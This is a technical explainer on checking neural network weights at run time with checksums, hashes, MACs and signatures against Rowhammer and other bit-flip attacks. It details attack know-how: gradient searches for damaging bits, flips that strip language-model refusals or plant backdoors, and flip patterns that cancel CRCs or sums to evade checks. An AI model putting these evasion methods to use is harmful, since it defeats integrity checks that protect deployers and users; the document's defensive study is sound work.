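# Checksums, Hashes and Signatures for Checking Neural Network Weights at Run Time

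## How a running model's weights are stored and how they get changed

Run-time weight checking tests whether a neural network's weights have changed since its owner deployed it, while the network is in use. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the network turns an input into an output. A small speech or image classifier has tens of thousands of weights, and a large language model has billions. They stay in computer memory while the model runs, and a hardware fault, or someone acting deliberately, can change a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, which is called a bit flip.

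Most bit flips in a large network have no effect that a user would notice, but a few chosen ones can reduce an image classifier to guessing or remove a language model's safety refusals. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) describes earlier work that removed the refusals with fewer than 25 flips. The defence is to compute a short number from the clean weights, store it somewhere safe, and recompute it later to check that it still matches.

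### From the file to the arithmetic units

A model's weights start out in a file on disk. A loading program reads the file into host memory, which is the main processor's DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), then copies the weights into the DRAM on the accelerator, usually a graphics card (GPU). Workstation cards mostly use a type of DRAM called GDDR, while data-centre cards such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100 use stacked DRAM chips called HBM. To run an input through the network, the GPU copies weights from its DRAM into small, fast caches on the GPU chip, uses them, and overwrites the cached copies with the next weights. A large model doesn't fit in the cache, so every pass through the network reads the weights from DRAM again.

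An attacker can alter a weight at most points on this path. Anyone with write access to the disk can change the file. In host memory, most attacks on real systems have targeted the page cache, the operating system's copy of recently read files. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) instead corrupted weights that a running program had already loaded into its own memory, without touching the model file. GPU memory is vulnerable to the same kind of tampering. In *RADAR*, a checksum defence for weights, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) assume that the attacker cannot access the on-chip cache. On-chip memory is SRAM, which holds each bit in a small circuit rather than as charge that leaks. Any check that keeps data in SRAM depends on the assumption that attackers cannot access it.

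Weights can also move from GPU memory back to host memory. Under unified virtual memory, which gives the main processor and the GPU one shared address space, the driver moves data to whichever side last accessed it. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that when GPU memory fills up, the driver moves the least recently used data back to the host. A weight that was intact in GPU memory may therefore be altered in host memory before it returns to the GPU.

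### Eight-bit weights and what a flip does to them

Training usually produces weights as floating-point numbers. To save space, deployers often quantize them, which means storing each weight as a small integer and letting many weights share one scale factor. If z is the stored integer, s the scale and z₀ an offset called the zero point, the weight that the network computes with is

w = s(z − z₀).

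In the common symmetric variant, z₀ is 0. One scale may apply to a whole tensor (an array of weights), one channel of it, or a short block of weights.

An 8-bit integer in two's complement has the value −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀, where each b is 0 or 1. It can run from −128 to 127. Take a weight of 0.05 with a scale of 0.01, so that the stored integer is 5:

| Bit flipped | Stored bits | Integer | Weight |
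|---|---|---|---|
| none | 00000101 | 5 | 0.05 |
| lowest (b₀) | 00000100 | 4 | 0.04 |
| second-highest (b₆) | 01000101 | 69 | 0.69 |
| most significant (b₇) | 10000101 | −123 | −1.23 |

The most significant bit (MSB) is the only bit with a negative place value. Flipping it from 0 to 1 subtracts 128 from the integer, and flipping it from 1 to 0 adds 128, so a weight near zero ends up close to one end of the range with its sign reversed.

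Many models keep their weights in 16-bit floating point, where flipping one bit can change a weight far more than in an 8-bit model. Each number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction. For an ordinary weight between −1 and 1 in the FP16 format, flipping the top exponent bit multiplies the value by 65,536, so 0.05 becomes roughly 3,277. In BF16, which has a wider exponent, the factor is 2¹²⁸, and the result may be infinite or not a number (NaN). Guo and colleagues describe 8-bit models as the harder target because no flip can push a weight outside the fixed range.

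### Rowhammer

DRAM stores each bit as charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory controller has to keep refreshing every row of cells, at least once every 16 or 32 milliseconds in GDDR6. A row holds one or two kilobytes, enough for one or two thousand 8-bit weights. To read from a row, the chip activates the whole row, which slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows. If enough activations happen between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row loses so much charge that its bit reads as the opposite value.

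In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory so often that bits flip in a neighbouring row. This is a security problem because the program needs no permission to read or write that neighbouring row. The number of activations required has fallen as memory cells have shrunk. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites laboratory measurements of 139,000 for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for the low-power LPDDR4. Manufacturers responded with target row refresh, a circuit inside the chip that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. Researchers have bypassed it on DDR4 by mixing decoy accesses with the real ones. The first attack on DDR5 worked on only one module out of ten, but Guo and colleagues report that a later one flips bits on DDR5 reliably.

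Rowhammer can flip only a small fraction of the cells in a memory chip. Each chip has its own fixed set of these cells, and each cell flips in only one fixed direction. An attacker has to find such cells and then get the victim's data placed in them. Abumandour and colleagues calculate that on a module with 0.01 flippable bits per million, an attacker who has searched one gibibyte has a 0.0026 probability of being able to flip one particular bit.

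### Why ten flips can ruin a model when a hundred barely matter

The progressive bit-flip attack (PBFA) is a search for the bits that do the most damage when flipped. The attacker usually has a copy of the model and a small set of sample inputs. For each weight, they compute a gradient, which measures how quickly the model's error grows as that weight changes. They flip the most damaging bit in their copy, recompute the gradients, and repeat. This produces a short list of bit positions, which the attacker must still flip in the victim's memory using Rowhammer or another method.

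Li and colleagues ran this search 100 times on each of two 8-bit image classifiers. Ten bit flips lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on the thousand-class ImageNet test from about 70% to an average of 0.18%, which is close to guessing. ResNet-20, a smaller network, fell from above 90% to 18% on a ten-class test. By contrast, flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than 1% in the original paper on the attack, which they cite.

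A first-order approximation explains most of the gap. If L is the model's error and gᵢ the gradient for weight i, then a set of small changes Δwᵢ alters the error by about

ΔL ≈ Σ gᵢ Δwᵢ.

ResNet-18 has around 11 million weights, or some 90 million bits at 8 bits each. Of 100 flips scattered over them at random, only 12 or 13 should hit an MSB. Most of those will hit weights with little influence on the output, and the terms of the sum will have mixed signs and partly cancel. The search picks bits for which gᵢ and Δwᵢ are both large in magnitude and their product is positive. These are mostly the MSBs of small weights. Flipping one makes the weight one of the largest in its layer, which distorts the layer's output on every input whose signal passes through that weight. The formula is inaccurate for a jump of 128 steps, which is one reason to recompute it after each flip. Recomputing also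 lets each new flip build on the damage from earlier ones.

Random bit flips are harmless only when they are spread evenly over all the bits. Quantized models keep a few small tensors at higher precision, including the biases (constants added to a channel's output) and the normalization weights of language models. Abumandour and colleagues flipped single random bits in the high-precision and 8-bit tensors. In ResNet-18, a flip in a high-precision tensor reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median loss for a flip in an 8-bit tensor was zero. Their attack, CoarseHammer, therefore uses any flip it can cause in the high-precision tensors and needs neither the weights nor gradients. In ideal conditions, its median successful run needed at most 24 flips on each of ten models, four of them language models. In the six image and speech models, 8-bit tensors hold between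 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits, so a check that covers only the 8-bit weights looks nearly complete but misses the bits that are easiest to exploit.

### Results on real hardware

Much of the literature on bit-flip attacks simulates the flips in software, but CoarseHammer worked on a real desktop machine with an Intel processor, current software and target row refresh active. The median attack reduced the accuracy of four language models on a multiple-choice test to 25%, the score expected from guessing, and reduced the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-50 from 96% to 21%.

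In 2025, Lin and colleagues were the first to show Rowhammer on a discrete graphics card. Their attack, GPUHammer, produced eight bit flips in the GDDR6 memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. In their setup, two customers use the GPU in turns and error correction is switched off. Flipping the top exponent bit of a single FP16 weight cut the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%.

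Early in 2026 two more attacks, GeForge and GDDRHammer, used such bit flips to corrupt the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which memory a program may use. Tom's Hardware reports that most of 25 GDDR6 cards tested were vulnerable and that cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7 memory resisted the attacks. GPUBreach, from the Toronto group behind GPUHammer, also corrupted page tables to read and write all of an A6000's memory, and then took control of the host computer. Lin and colleagues also used GPUBreach to change one branch instruction in NVIDIA's matrix library, which cut accuracy from up to 80% to zero without changing any weights. GPUBreach enlarges the threat that a check must address, because an attacker who controls the page tables can rewrite any weight and anything else in GPU memory, instead of damaging only the few weights stored in flippable cells.

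The number of available flips then rose steeply. GPUThor, which Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) will present in November, hammers the critical rows harder than the decoys. The figures below, which they compiled, are scaled up from a few memory banks on each card:

| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
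| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

The best published attack on DDR4 host memory reaches about 550,000. GPUThor flipped no bits on the HBM, GDDR6X and newer GDDR6 cards it tested, so nobody has publicly shown the attack on the data-centre cards that serve most large models. However, laboratory tests of bare HBM2 chips have produced flips at around 20,000 activations, so HBM cells are not immune.

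### What error-correcting memory stops

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores a few extra bits with each small piece of data. Lin and colleagues infer that on the A6000 one extra byte protects every 16 bytes, or sixteen 8-bit weights. The hardware corrects one flipped bit in each piece and detects two, so it would correct ten chosen flips if they fell in ten different pieces. Three flips in one piece can look like a single error in a fourth bit. The hardware then flips that bit too, logs a corrected error and continues with wrong data.

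With ECC on, GPUThor caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption in four banks of an A6000. An uncorrectable error shuts the GPU down until someone resets it, but programs already running can keep using the bad data for up to 10 milliseconds. GPUThor exploited both kinds of error to gain full control of the host, although the uncorrectable ones were enough only when the host did not restrict the GPU's access to host memory. It did not use these errors to attack a model's weights, but it did gain write access to GPU memory. ECC does not protect against ordinary writes, because the hardware computes new correction bits for whatever a program stores.

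NVIDIA has changed its advice in response. In a notice of July 9, 2025, it recommended switching ECC on and, according to IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, a mailing-list copy of a press report, pointed out that the GPUHammer card had run without it. In August 2026 it published a new notice on GPUThor. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools research computers, relayed the guidance to its members, which was to enable ECC, restrict the GPU's access to host memory, watch the error counters, and not treat ECC as a complete mitigation by itself. Many machines still run without ECC. It takes up about 6% of a GDDR card's memory and slows the card by up to 10%, and the GPUBreach team found two cloud providers that leave it off by default.

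### Kinds of check, and the limits of checking at load time

To detect a change that the hardware misses, a program must compare the weights with a record of the clean ones. A check value is a short number that a program computes from the weights and compares with a stored reference value, which the deployer computes beforehand from the clean model (papers often call it "golden"). A digest is the output of a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which condenses data of any length into a short string and makes it infeasible to find different data with the same digest. A message authentication code (MAC) is a check value that only the holder of a secret key can compute or verify. A digital signature is a value that someone makes with a private key and anyone with the matching public key can verify.

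A program can use any of these when the model loads. It hashes the file, compares the digest with the published one, and refuses to continue if they differ. This catches a damaged download or a replaced file, but it can't detect later changes in memory, because the check reads the file and the GPU reads a different copy. If a bit flips in GPU memory after loading, the file on disk still has the right bytes, so hashing it again yields the right digest while the model answers with altered weights. An attacker can also cause flips quickly. With ECC off, GPUThor needed between 0.6 and 1.2 minutes on each of four cards to find usable flips and take over the machine. To catch such a change, a check has to repeatedly read the weights from the memory that feeds the processor. The interval between checks largely determines the exposure window, the time during which a model can use altered weights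 before anyone notices.

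## Matching the kind of check to the attacker

Anyone who builds a weight check has to decide first what it must detect, because a check that catches nearly every hardware fault may miss a change designed to get past it. The weakest threat is random faults. Next is an attacker who flips damaging bits without knowing that a check exists, then one who knows how the check works but not its secret, then one who can also read memory. The strongest is an attacker who can write any value to memory and restore old contents.

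### Random faults

Engineers have three low-overhead checks for noise. A parity bit records whether a group of bits holds an odd or even number of 1s, so it catches any odd number of flips and misses any even number. An additive checksum adds up the weights and keeps a few bits of the sum. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats the data as a long polynomial with coefficients 0 and 1, divides it by a fixed generator polynomial and keeps the remainder. A CRC can be guaranteed to catch every one-bit or two-bit error, which Li and colleagues say needs 7 check bits for a group of eight 8-bit weights and 13 for a group of 512.

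For larger errors the guarantee gives way to a probability. Suppose a fault scrambles the data so thoroughly that the new check value is equally likely to be any of the 2ᵗ values that t bits can hold. It then matches the stored value with probability

P(miss) = 2⁻ᵗ.

A t-bit check misses random damage to the weights it covers with probability 2⁻ᵗ. That is 1/4 for the two-bit check in RADAR, 1/256 for the 8-bit hash that *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) computes over a network's most vulnerable layers, and about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for a 128-bit tag. If a fault scrambles n separately checked groups, they all go undetected with probability 2⁻ᵗⁿ, so with two-bit checks and ten scrambled groups, this happens about once in a million times.

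The formula is unreliable for one or two isolated flips, because whether a check detects them depends on its structure. For example, a parity bit always detects a single flip but never detects a pair.

### Flips chosen without regard to the check

PBFA's flips are far from random, but a lightweight check can still catch them if it covers the bits PBFA usually flips and the attacker ignores the check. In Li and colleagues' runs, all 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 and 913 of 1,000 in ResNet-18 hit MSBs. When the groups of weights were small, two flips seldom fell in the same group, so a parity bit over each group's MSBs catches most of the flips.

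Other attacks flip different bits. In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) planted backdoors in image classifiers running on an Intel processor's built-in GPU, which shares DRAM with the main processor. A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever an input contains a trigger pattern, and leaves other inputs mostly unaffected. Wang and colleagues designed each backdoor around the flips that were possible in their memory chips, which came to 70 in 8-bit ResNet-20 and 1,513 in 8-bit ResNet-50. Those flips need not be in MSBs, so checking only the high-order bits is a poor defence against this attack.

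A short check over all the bits works well against this kind of attacker. The ResNet-20 backdoor altered 18 memory pages of 4 KiB each. If every page had its own 8-bit check value and the flips behaved like random changes, the probability that all 18 altered pages would pass the check is 2⁻¹⁴⁴.

### An attacker who knows the algorithm

An attacker who knows that the check adds up the weights can choose bit flips that cancel out. Flipping the most significant bit of one weight from 0 to 1 and that of another from 1 to 0 leaves the sum unchanged.

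A CRC has a similar weakness. Write ⊕ for exclusive-or (XOR), c for the CRC, x for the stored data and e for an error pattern with a 1 at each flipped bit. Then

c(x ⊕ e) = c(x) ⊕ c(e).

Some CRCs also mix in a constant, which cancels when the checksums are compared. The altered data pass exactly when c(e) = 0, which happens when e, read as a polynomial, is a multiple of the generator. This condition doesn't depend on x, so an attacker who knows none of the weights can still work out a pattern of changes that will pass the check.

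An 8-bit CRC with generator x⁸ + x² + x + 1 can be computed over a block of 8-bit weights, reading each weight from its highest bit to its lowest. This CRC stays the same if an attacker flips the highest bit and the two lowest bits of any weight in the block, along with the highest bit of the next weight. If both weights were 5, for example, they would become −122 and −123.

Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner (2001), in *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, used this property against WEP, an early encryption protocol for wireless networks. WEP attached a 32-bit CRC to each message m and encrypted the pair by XOR with a secret stream of bits k. An attacker who picks a change d and applies d and c(d) to the encrypted pair gets

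(k ⊕ ⟨m, c(m)⟩) ⊕ ⟨d, c(d)⟩ = k ⊕ ⟨m ⊕ d, c(m ⊕ d)⟩.

The result is a valid encryption of the altered message, and the attacker has learned neither m nor k. Encrypting a CRC therefore doesn't turn it into a MAC.

Encrypting the weights without any check is weaker still. *Tessera* (2026), a design for feeding encrypted weights to edge accelerators, uses AES in counter mode. This mode also works by XOR, so flipping a bit of the encrypted weights flips the same bit of the decrypted weights. The paper calls the lack of integrity protection "a security-critical gap".

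Such patterns are harder to produce with Rowhammer than one would expect from the algebra alone, because the attacker needs a suitable cell at each of the four positions. A CRC therefore makes a Rowhammer attack harder without guaranteeing detection, but it does not hinder someone with ordinary write access.

One remedy is to keep part of the calculation secret. RADAR groups weights that lie far apart, then negates some of them according to a secret key before adding up each group. Li and colleagues tested it against an attacker who adds ten bit flips meant to cancel the effect of the ten damaging ones on the sums. Detection stayed close to normal with these interleaved groups but fell sharply when neighbouring weights shared a group.

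*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) hides the grouping of an error-correcting code in the same way. The code can repair up to four flipped bits in each codeword, and a secret key decides which weights share a codeword. The experiments made 500 PBFA flips in each of six settings. When codewords covered neighbouring weights, between 9 and 49 codewords could not be repaired. With the keyed grouping, all codewords could be repaired in five of the six settings. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the attacker picks flips without knowing the grouping. An attacker who has the key can put five flips into one codeword and defeat the correction there.

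### How large the secret must be

An attacker can guess a secret online, by attacking the live system and risking an alarm each time, or offline, by testing candidates on their own computer. To guess offline, the attacker needs some way to tell whether a candidate is correct without using the live system.

RADAR's mask key has 16 bits per layer, which allows 65,536 keys. An attacker who has the weights, knows the grouping and sees some reference values can try them all in well under a second. Each two-bit reference value rules out about three quarters of the wrong keys, so a dozen groups should leave only the right one. The key is therefore safe only while the reference values are hidden. A 128-bit MAC key doesn't depend on hiding them, because trying every key at a billion guesses a second would take about 10²² years.

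Keeping RADAR's grouping secret matters more than lengthening its mask key, which would still let some pairs of flips through. Two MSB flips in one group change the masked sum by a magnitude of either 0 or 256, depending on the signs that the mask gives the two weights. If the signs are random, the check misses the pair half the time, twice the rate of 1/4 that the two-bit formula predicts. If the 16-bit key repeats along a group of 512 weights, weights 16 places apart always get the same sign, and an attacker who knows the grouping can choose flips that are certain to cancel.

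A short check can be enough against online guessing if the system limits the number of attempts. With a t-bit check, the chance that at least one of q attempts passes is at most q · 2⁻ᵗ. Suppose a system with one 8-bit hash responds to each alarm by reloading the model and continuing. An attacker who tries a new set of bit flips each time has even odds of success after about 177 attempts. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a hardware scheme that authenticates language-model data as the chip reads it, locks a key after 64 failures. With 128-bit tags, this limits the attacker's total chance of success to about 2⁻¹²².

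### An attacker who can read memory

Operating system permissions don't fully protect secrets in DRAM. The survey *Fundamentally Understanding and Solving RowHammer* (2022) describes RAMBleed, an attack that uses bit flips to infer data the attacker has no permission to read. RAMBleed's developers used it to extract an encryption key from OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program. A later attack recovered a neural network's weights by similar means. GPUBreach could read all of the A6000 card's memory directly.

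An attacker who can read the hidden mask or ordering that a check relies on can evade the check. Javaheripi and Koushanfar show that after one weight in a layer has changed, exactly one value of a second altered weight restores the original hash. An attacker who doesn't know the ordering has a 1/256 chance of picking that value, but one who has read the ordering and the hash table can calculate it.

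A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 needs no secret. Finding altered weights with the same digest as the original takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, even for someone who knows the weights, the algorithm and the reference digest. If the attacker prepared the original model, they can search for any two models with the same digest, which takes only about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

The digest has to be long because an attacker can search for a match entirely offline. If a deployer kept only 32 bits of the digest, an attacker testing a million variants a second would expect to find a match after about 72 minutes.

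The reference digest can be public, but the attacker must not be able to overwrite it. Wang and colleagues tested a SHA-256 check as a defence against their own attack. The check hashes the weights once, after the GPU has access to them and just before the first inference, and takes 206 milliseconds for the 24.3 MiB of 8-bit ResNet-50. They don't specify where the reference digest is stored, which determines which attackers the check can stop. If the digest is in trusted storage, the check works even against an attacker with full knowledge of the system.

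### An attacker who can write anything

If the digest is stored in ordinary memory beside the weights, an attacker with write access can change the weights, hash them again and replace the digest. MITRE, which catalogues attack techniques, calls this checksum spoofing. The attack works against SHA-256 as well as a CRC, because neither calculation uses a secret.

Rowhammer alone would rarely let an attacker change the stored digest to match the altered model. The digests of the clean and altered models differ in about 128 of their 256 bits, and the attacker would have to flip exactly those bits, each in the right direction. GPUBreach gives the attacker unrestricted write access, so they could overwrite the stored digest directly.

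A MAC's tag can be stored beside the weights, because an attacker without the key can overwrite it but has only a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of guessing the correct 128-bit value. This matters most when a model has too many blocks to keep a reference value for each one in on-chip memory. *Tessera* proposes a tag for every cache line, the small unit in which data arrive from DRAM, and rejects storing the resulting millions of tags on-chip.

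A MAC alone doesn't detect that someone has restored old data, because an old block still verifies with its old tag. Detecting this requires either a tag that also depends on a version number the attacker cannot reset, or a digest of the current tags in trusted storage. If the device instead keeps a single digest of the current weights in trusted storage, that is enough, because old weights don't match it.

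### When the verifier should not be able to sign

Whoever can verify a MAC can also create one, because both operations use the same key. If a company ships a model to a million devices with one shared key, anyone who extracts the key from one device can produce valid tags for altered weights on all of them. Qi and colleagues avoid this by giving every device its own key, so the checks have to be prepared separately for each device.

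With a digital signature, the company signs the model once using a private key that never leaves its premises, and the devices hold only the public key. An attacker who extracts the public key can't use it to sign a model, but one who replaces it with their own can make the device accept any model they sign. The public key therefore belongs in trusted storage.

### Where to keep reference values and keys

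| Check | Attacker must not read | Attacker must not overwrite |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum with a secret mask, grouping or order | the secret and the reference values | the secret and the reference values |
| Unkeyed SHA-256 digest | nothing | the reference digest |
| MAC | the key | the key |
| Digital signature | nothing on the device | the public key |

Every row also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the program that makes the comparison.

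RADAR keeps its keys, interleaving distance and reference values in on-chip SRAM, where the reference values for ResNet-18 take up 5.6 KB. On a graphics card, trusted storage excludes the card's own DRAM. If GPUBreach is a realistic threat, it also excludes host memory, because that attack ended in control of the host. Qi and colleagues get their keys from a hardware root of trust, a protected part of the chip, and the keys never leave it.

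A key can still leak while software uses it. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) describes an attack on a system whose memory counts how often each row is activated, as a defence against Rowhammer. By measuring memory delays, an attacker could recover 64 of the 128 key bits from an AES implementation that looks up tables at addresses which depend on the key. A MAC built on AES should therefore run in hardware, or in code whose memory accesses don't depend on the key.

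Javaheripi and Koushanfar also assume on-chip SRAM, but they add that their secrets are immune to Rowhammer even without it, because they take up less than 5 KB and so are hard to hit. They cite *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) for this, but that paper gives reasons to doubt the claim. Its "surgical" attacker finds suitable memory cells in advance and, given a precise way of placing the victim's data in them, can succeed every time.

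Five kilobytes fit in two or three pages, and Wang and colleagues placed between 18 and 342 chosen pages correctly in all six configurations. Those pages came from a model file that the attacker could also open, which makes them easier to place than private memory. Still, small size has not protected other data. *Intrinsic Rowhammer PUFs* (2019) recounts earlier attacks that gained administrator rights by flipping bits in page-table entries, which are a few bytes each.

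A flip is also no longer unlikely to land there by chance. If flippable bits are spread evenly, 5 KB of an A6000's memory contains 0.00008 of them at GPUHammer's rate. The same amount of memory contains about two at GPUThor's rate on an A5000, and about three at the rate of the best DDR4 attack.

An attacker who happens to flip a bit of a stored hash makes it disagree with intact weights, which causes a false alarm and a needless reload but doesn't hide an attack. To hide altered weights, the attacker has to change the old hash into the new one, which requires knowing the new one. Size offers some protection against attackers who change the hash blindly, but none against an attacker who reads the ordering from memory, so the secrets belong in SRAM.

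### Changing keys

Changing a secret limits the damage from a leak and makes whatever an attacker has learned from failed attempts useless. The deployer has to calculate the new reference values or tags from a clean copy of the model. If they were calculated from the weights in memory, the check would accept any changes already made to those weights.

The work needed to change the secret depends on the scheme. Javaheripi and Koushanfar let the user choose a new ordering at any time, and the new reference value takes up one byte per hashed layer. SILK hides its checks inside the weights, so changing the key requires embedding them again, which takes about twice as long as quantizing the model without them. Each new key also gives the attacker another 64 attempts, so the total risk grows with each change. *Tessera* uses one key per model load and suggests a separate key for each layer as an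 extension, so that a leaked key would expose only that layer.

| Attacker | Minimum adequate check | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults | Parity for single flips; CRC for one or two flips | Reference values in reliable memory |
| Flips damaging bits, unaware of the check | Parity or additive sum over the MSBs against PBFA; CRC or 8-bit hash over all bits against other attacks | Flips don't reach the reference values |
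| Knows the algorithm but not its secret | Checksum or hash with a secret grouping or order | Secret and reference values in trusted storage; few attempts allowed |
| Can also read memory | Unkeyed SHA-256 digest | Digest where the attacker cannot write |
| Can write any value and restore old data | Unkeyed SHA-256 digest, or a MAC that covers a version number | Digest, or key and current version, in trusted storage |
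| Any of these, where the verifier must not be able to sign | Digital signature over the digest | Public key and current version in trusted storage |

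## Computing grouped checksums over the high-order bits

RADAR adds up groups of weights and keeps two bits of each sum as the check value. Two bits are too few to detect arbitrary changes reliably, but Li and colleagues chose them to match the flips that PBFA makes, and they detect those flips well. The program recomputes the check values on every inference as it fetches weights from DRAM, before it uses the weights.

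### Which bits the attack chooses

Li and colleagues recorded where the 1,000 PBFA flips in each of their two image classifiers fell:

| Model | MSB, 0 to 1 | MSB, 1 to 0 | Other bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 334 | 666 | 0 |
| ResNet-18 | 16 | 897 | 87 |

Their conclusion that PBFA always picks the MSB is slightly too strong, since 87 flips in ResNet-18 were in other bits. Nearly all the MSB flips in ResNet-18 went from 1 to 0, compared with two thirds in ResNet-20. The direction matters for a sum because flips in opposite directions cancel.

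Most of the targeted weights were small. In ResNet-20, 844 of the 1,000 had values between −32 and 32. In ResNet-18, 936 did, though the published counts add up to 979 instead of 1,000. RADAR sets the whole group to zero when a check fails, because most weights in a group are already close to zero.

The flips were also scattered, so two of them rarely fell in the same small group, but the frequency of such pairs grew faster than the group size.

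### The algorithm

The deployer runs the following steps on the clean model and stores the results as reference values. The device repeats the steps at run time for each layer.

1. Pad the layer with zeros until the number of weights, n, is a multiple of the group size G. This gives D = n/G groups.
2. Interleave, which means forming each group from weights that lie far apart. Group j contains the weights at positions j, j + D, j + 2D and so on, up to j + (G − 1)D.
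3. Mask, which means negating some of the weights. A secret key supplies one bit per weight, and a 0 means that the weight changes sign in the sum.
4. Add up each group. If σₜ is +1 or −1 according to the key, the sum is

M = Σ σₜ w_{j+tD}, for t = 0, …, G − 1.

5. Keep two bits of the sum:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2.

6. Compare both bits with the reference value. If either differs, the group has changed.

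With 128 weights and groups of 16, an example Li and colleagues also use, D is 8 and the first group contains positions 0, 8, 16, …, 120. But in their experiments they set the distance equal to G and added an offset of 3, without explaining exactly how the offset is applied. They also use N for both the number of groups and the number of weights in a group. Attempts to reproduce their figures will therefore probably give slightly different results.

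The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, including for negative numbers. Integer division in C rounds towards zero instead, so −98/128 gives 0 where the formula gives −1, and a program that uses it can miss a flipped MSB. In two's complement, S_A and S_B are bits 8 and 7 of M, counting the lowest bit as 0, and the expression (M & 511) >> 7 returns them together. Only the lowest nine bits of M matter, so a nine-bit sum that wraps around is enough. The program should widen each weight before negating it, because 128, the negative of −128, doesn't fit in a signed eight-bit integer.

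When interleaving spreads a group across a whole layer, the group's check can't finish until the layer's last weights arrive. The largest layers of ResNet-18 have about 2.4 million weights each, and the processor that Li and colleagues simulated has a 64 KB second-level cache. A program that checks such a layer before computing with it must therefore read it from DRAM twice, and a bit can flip between the two reads. It is safer to keep a running sum for every group, add each weight to its sum as the computation reads it, and hold back the layer's output until the comparison is done. With groups of 512 weights, one of those layers needs 4,608 nine-bit sums, or about 5 KB.

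### A worked example

Take a group of four weights: 5, −12, 30 and 7.

| State of the group | Mask | Sum M | S_A, S_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 30 | 0, 0 |
| MSB of 5 flipped | none | −98 | 1, 1 |
| MSBs of 5 and −12 flipped | none | 30 | 0, 0 |
| Clean | −12 negated | 54 | 0, 0 |
| MSBs of 5 and −12 flipped | −12 negated | −202 | 1, 0 |

The first flip turns 5 into −123, which changes both signature bits. The second turns −12 into 116, which adds back the 128 that the first removed, so the sum returns to 30 and the check misses both flips. If the key negates −12, the clean sum is 54. Each flip then lowers the sum by 128, which brings it to −202 and changes S_A, so the check detects them.

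### What the two bits miss

The check value depends only on the remainder of M after division by 512. The two bits divide the 512 possible remainders into four bands of 128, so the check catches exactly those changes that move the remainder into a different band.

Each MSB flip raises or lowers the sum by 128, so any odd number of flips changes the band. Two flips in the same direction change the sum by 256, which changes S_A. Two flips in opposite directions leave the sum unchanged, and four in the same direction change it by 512, which leaves the remainder unchanged.

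A flip in a lower bit changes the band only if the remainder is close enough to an edge. Flipping the second-highest bit moves the sum by 64, half the width of a band, so the check catches it about half the time. In the unmasked example, flipping that bit of 5 raises the sum from 30 to 94, and the check misses it. Flipping the same bit of −12 lowers the sum to −34, and the check catches it. Each further step down halves the chance again. If the remainders are spread evenly, a flip of bit b has a chance of

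P(caught) = 2ᵇ/128,

which for the lowest bit is 1 in 128. Averaged over the eight bits of a weight, that comes to about 25%. Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Crossfire*, a paper on defending networks that process graphs, describe RADAR as detecting most flips, including random ones. For isolated random flips in 8-bit weights this is too generous, although the flips that the check misses are mostly the ones that change a weight least.

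Flips in lower bits can also cancel out the effect of an MSB flip on the sum. If the attacker flips the MSB of 5 and the second-highest bits of 30 and 7, the weights become −123, −12, 94 and 71, which again add up to 30. The checksum is therefore guaranteed to detect an odd number of MSB flips only if no other bits in the group have changed.

| Flips in one group | Caught without a mask | Caught with a random mask |
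|---|---|---|
| One MSB | always | always |
| Two MSBs, same direction | always | half the time |
| Two MSBs, opposite directions | never | half the time |
| Three MSBs | always | always |
| Four MSBs, same direction | never | half the time |
| One second-highest bit | about half the time | about half the time |
| One lowest bit | about 1 in 128 | about 1 in 128 |

### Why masking and interleaving both matter

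When an even number of MSBs flip in one group, exactly half of the possible masks catch the flips, which is why the last column contains halves. Reversing the sign that the mask gives to one affected weight, with the other signs fixed, changes the total shift by 256, and this switches S_A between matching and not matching. Without a mask, two flips in random directions also cancel with probability one half, so masking doesn't lower the average chance of missing a pair.

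Against PBFA, masking can even raise the chance of missing a pair of flips. If two flips in a group take their directions independently from the counts for ResNet-18, they are opposite only about 3% of the time, so an unmasked sum would miss about 3% of pairs, while a masked one misses half. For ResNet-20, the figures are 44% and one half. Masking is useful against an attacker who knows the groups and picks opposite pairs on purpose. An unmasked sum misses every such pair, while a masked one misses each with probability one half, so ten pairs in ten different groups all go undetected about once in 1,024 attempts.

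This assumes that the key doesn't repeat along the group. A 16-bit key would repeat, but a deployer can avoid this by generating a separate sign for every weight from a 128-bit key, for instance with AES in counter mode.

Interleaving makes flips less likely to share a group. ResNet-18 has about 22,900 groups of 512 weights. If the attacker doesn't know how the weights are grouped, two flips land in the same group with a probability of roughly 1 in 22,900 and go undetected in half of those cases, so the chance of missing the pair is about 1 in 46,000.

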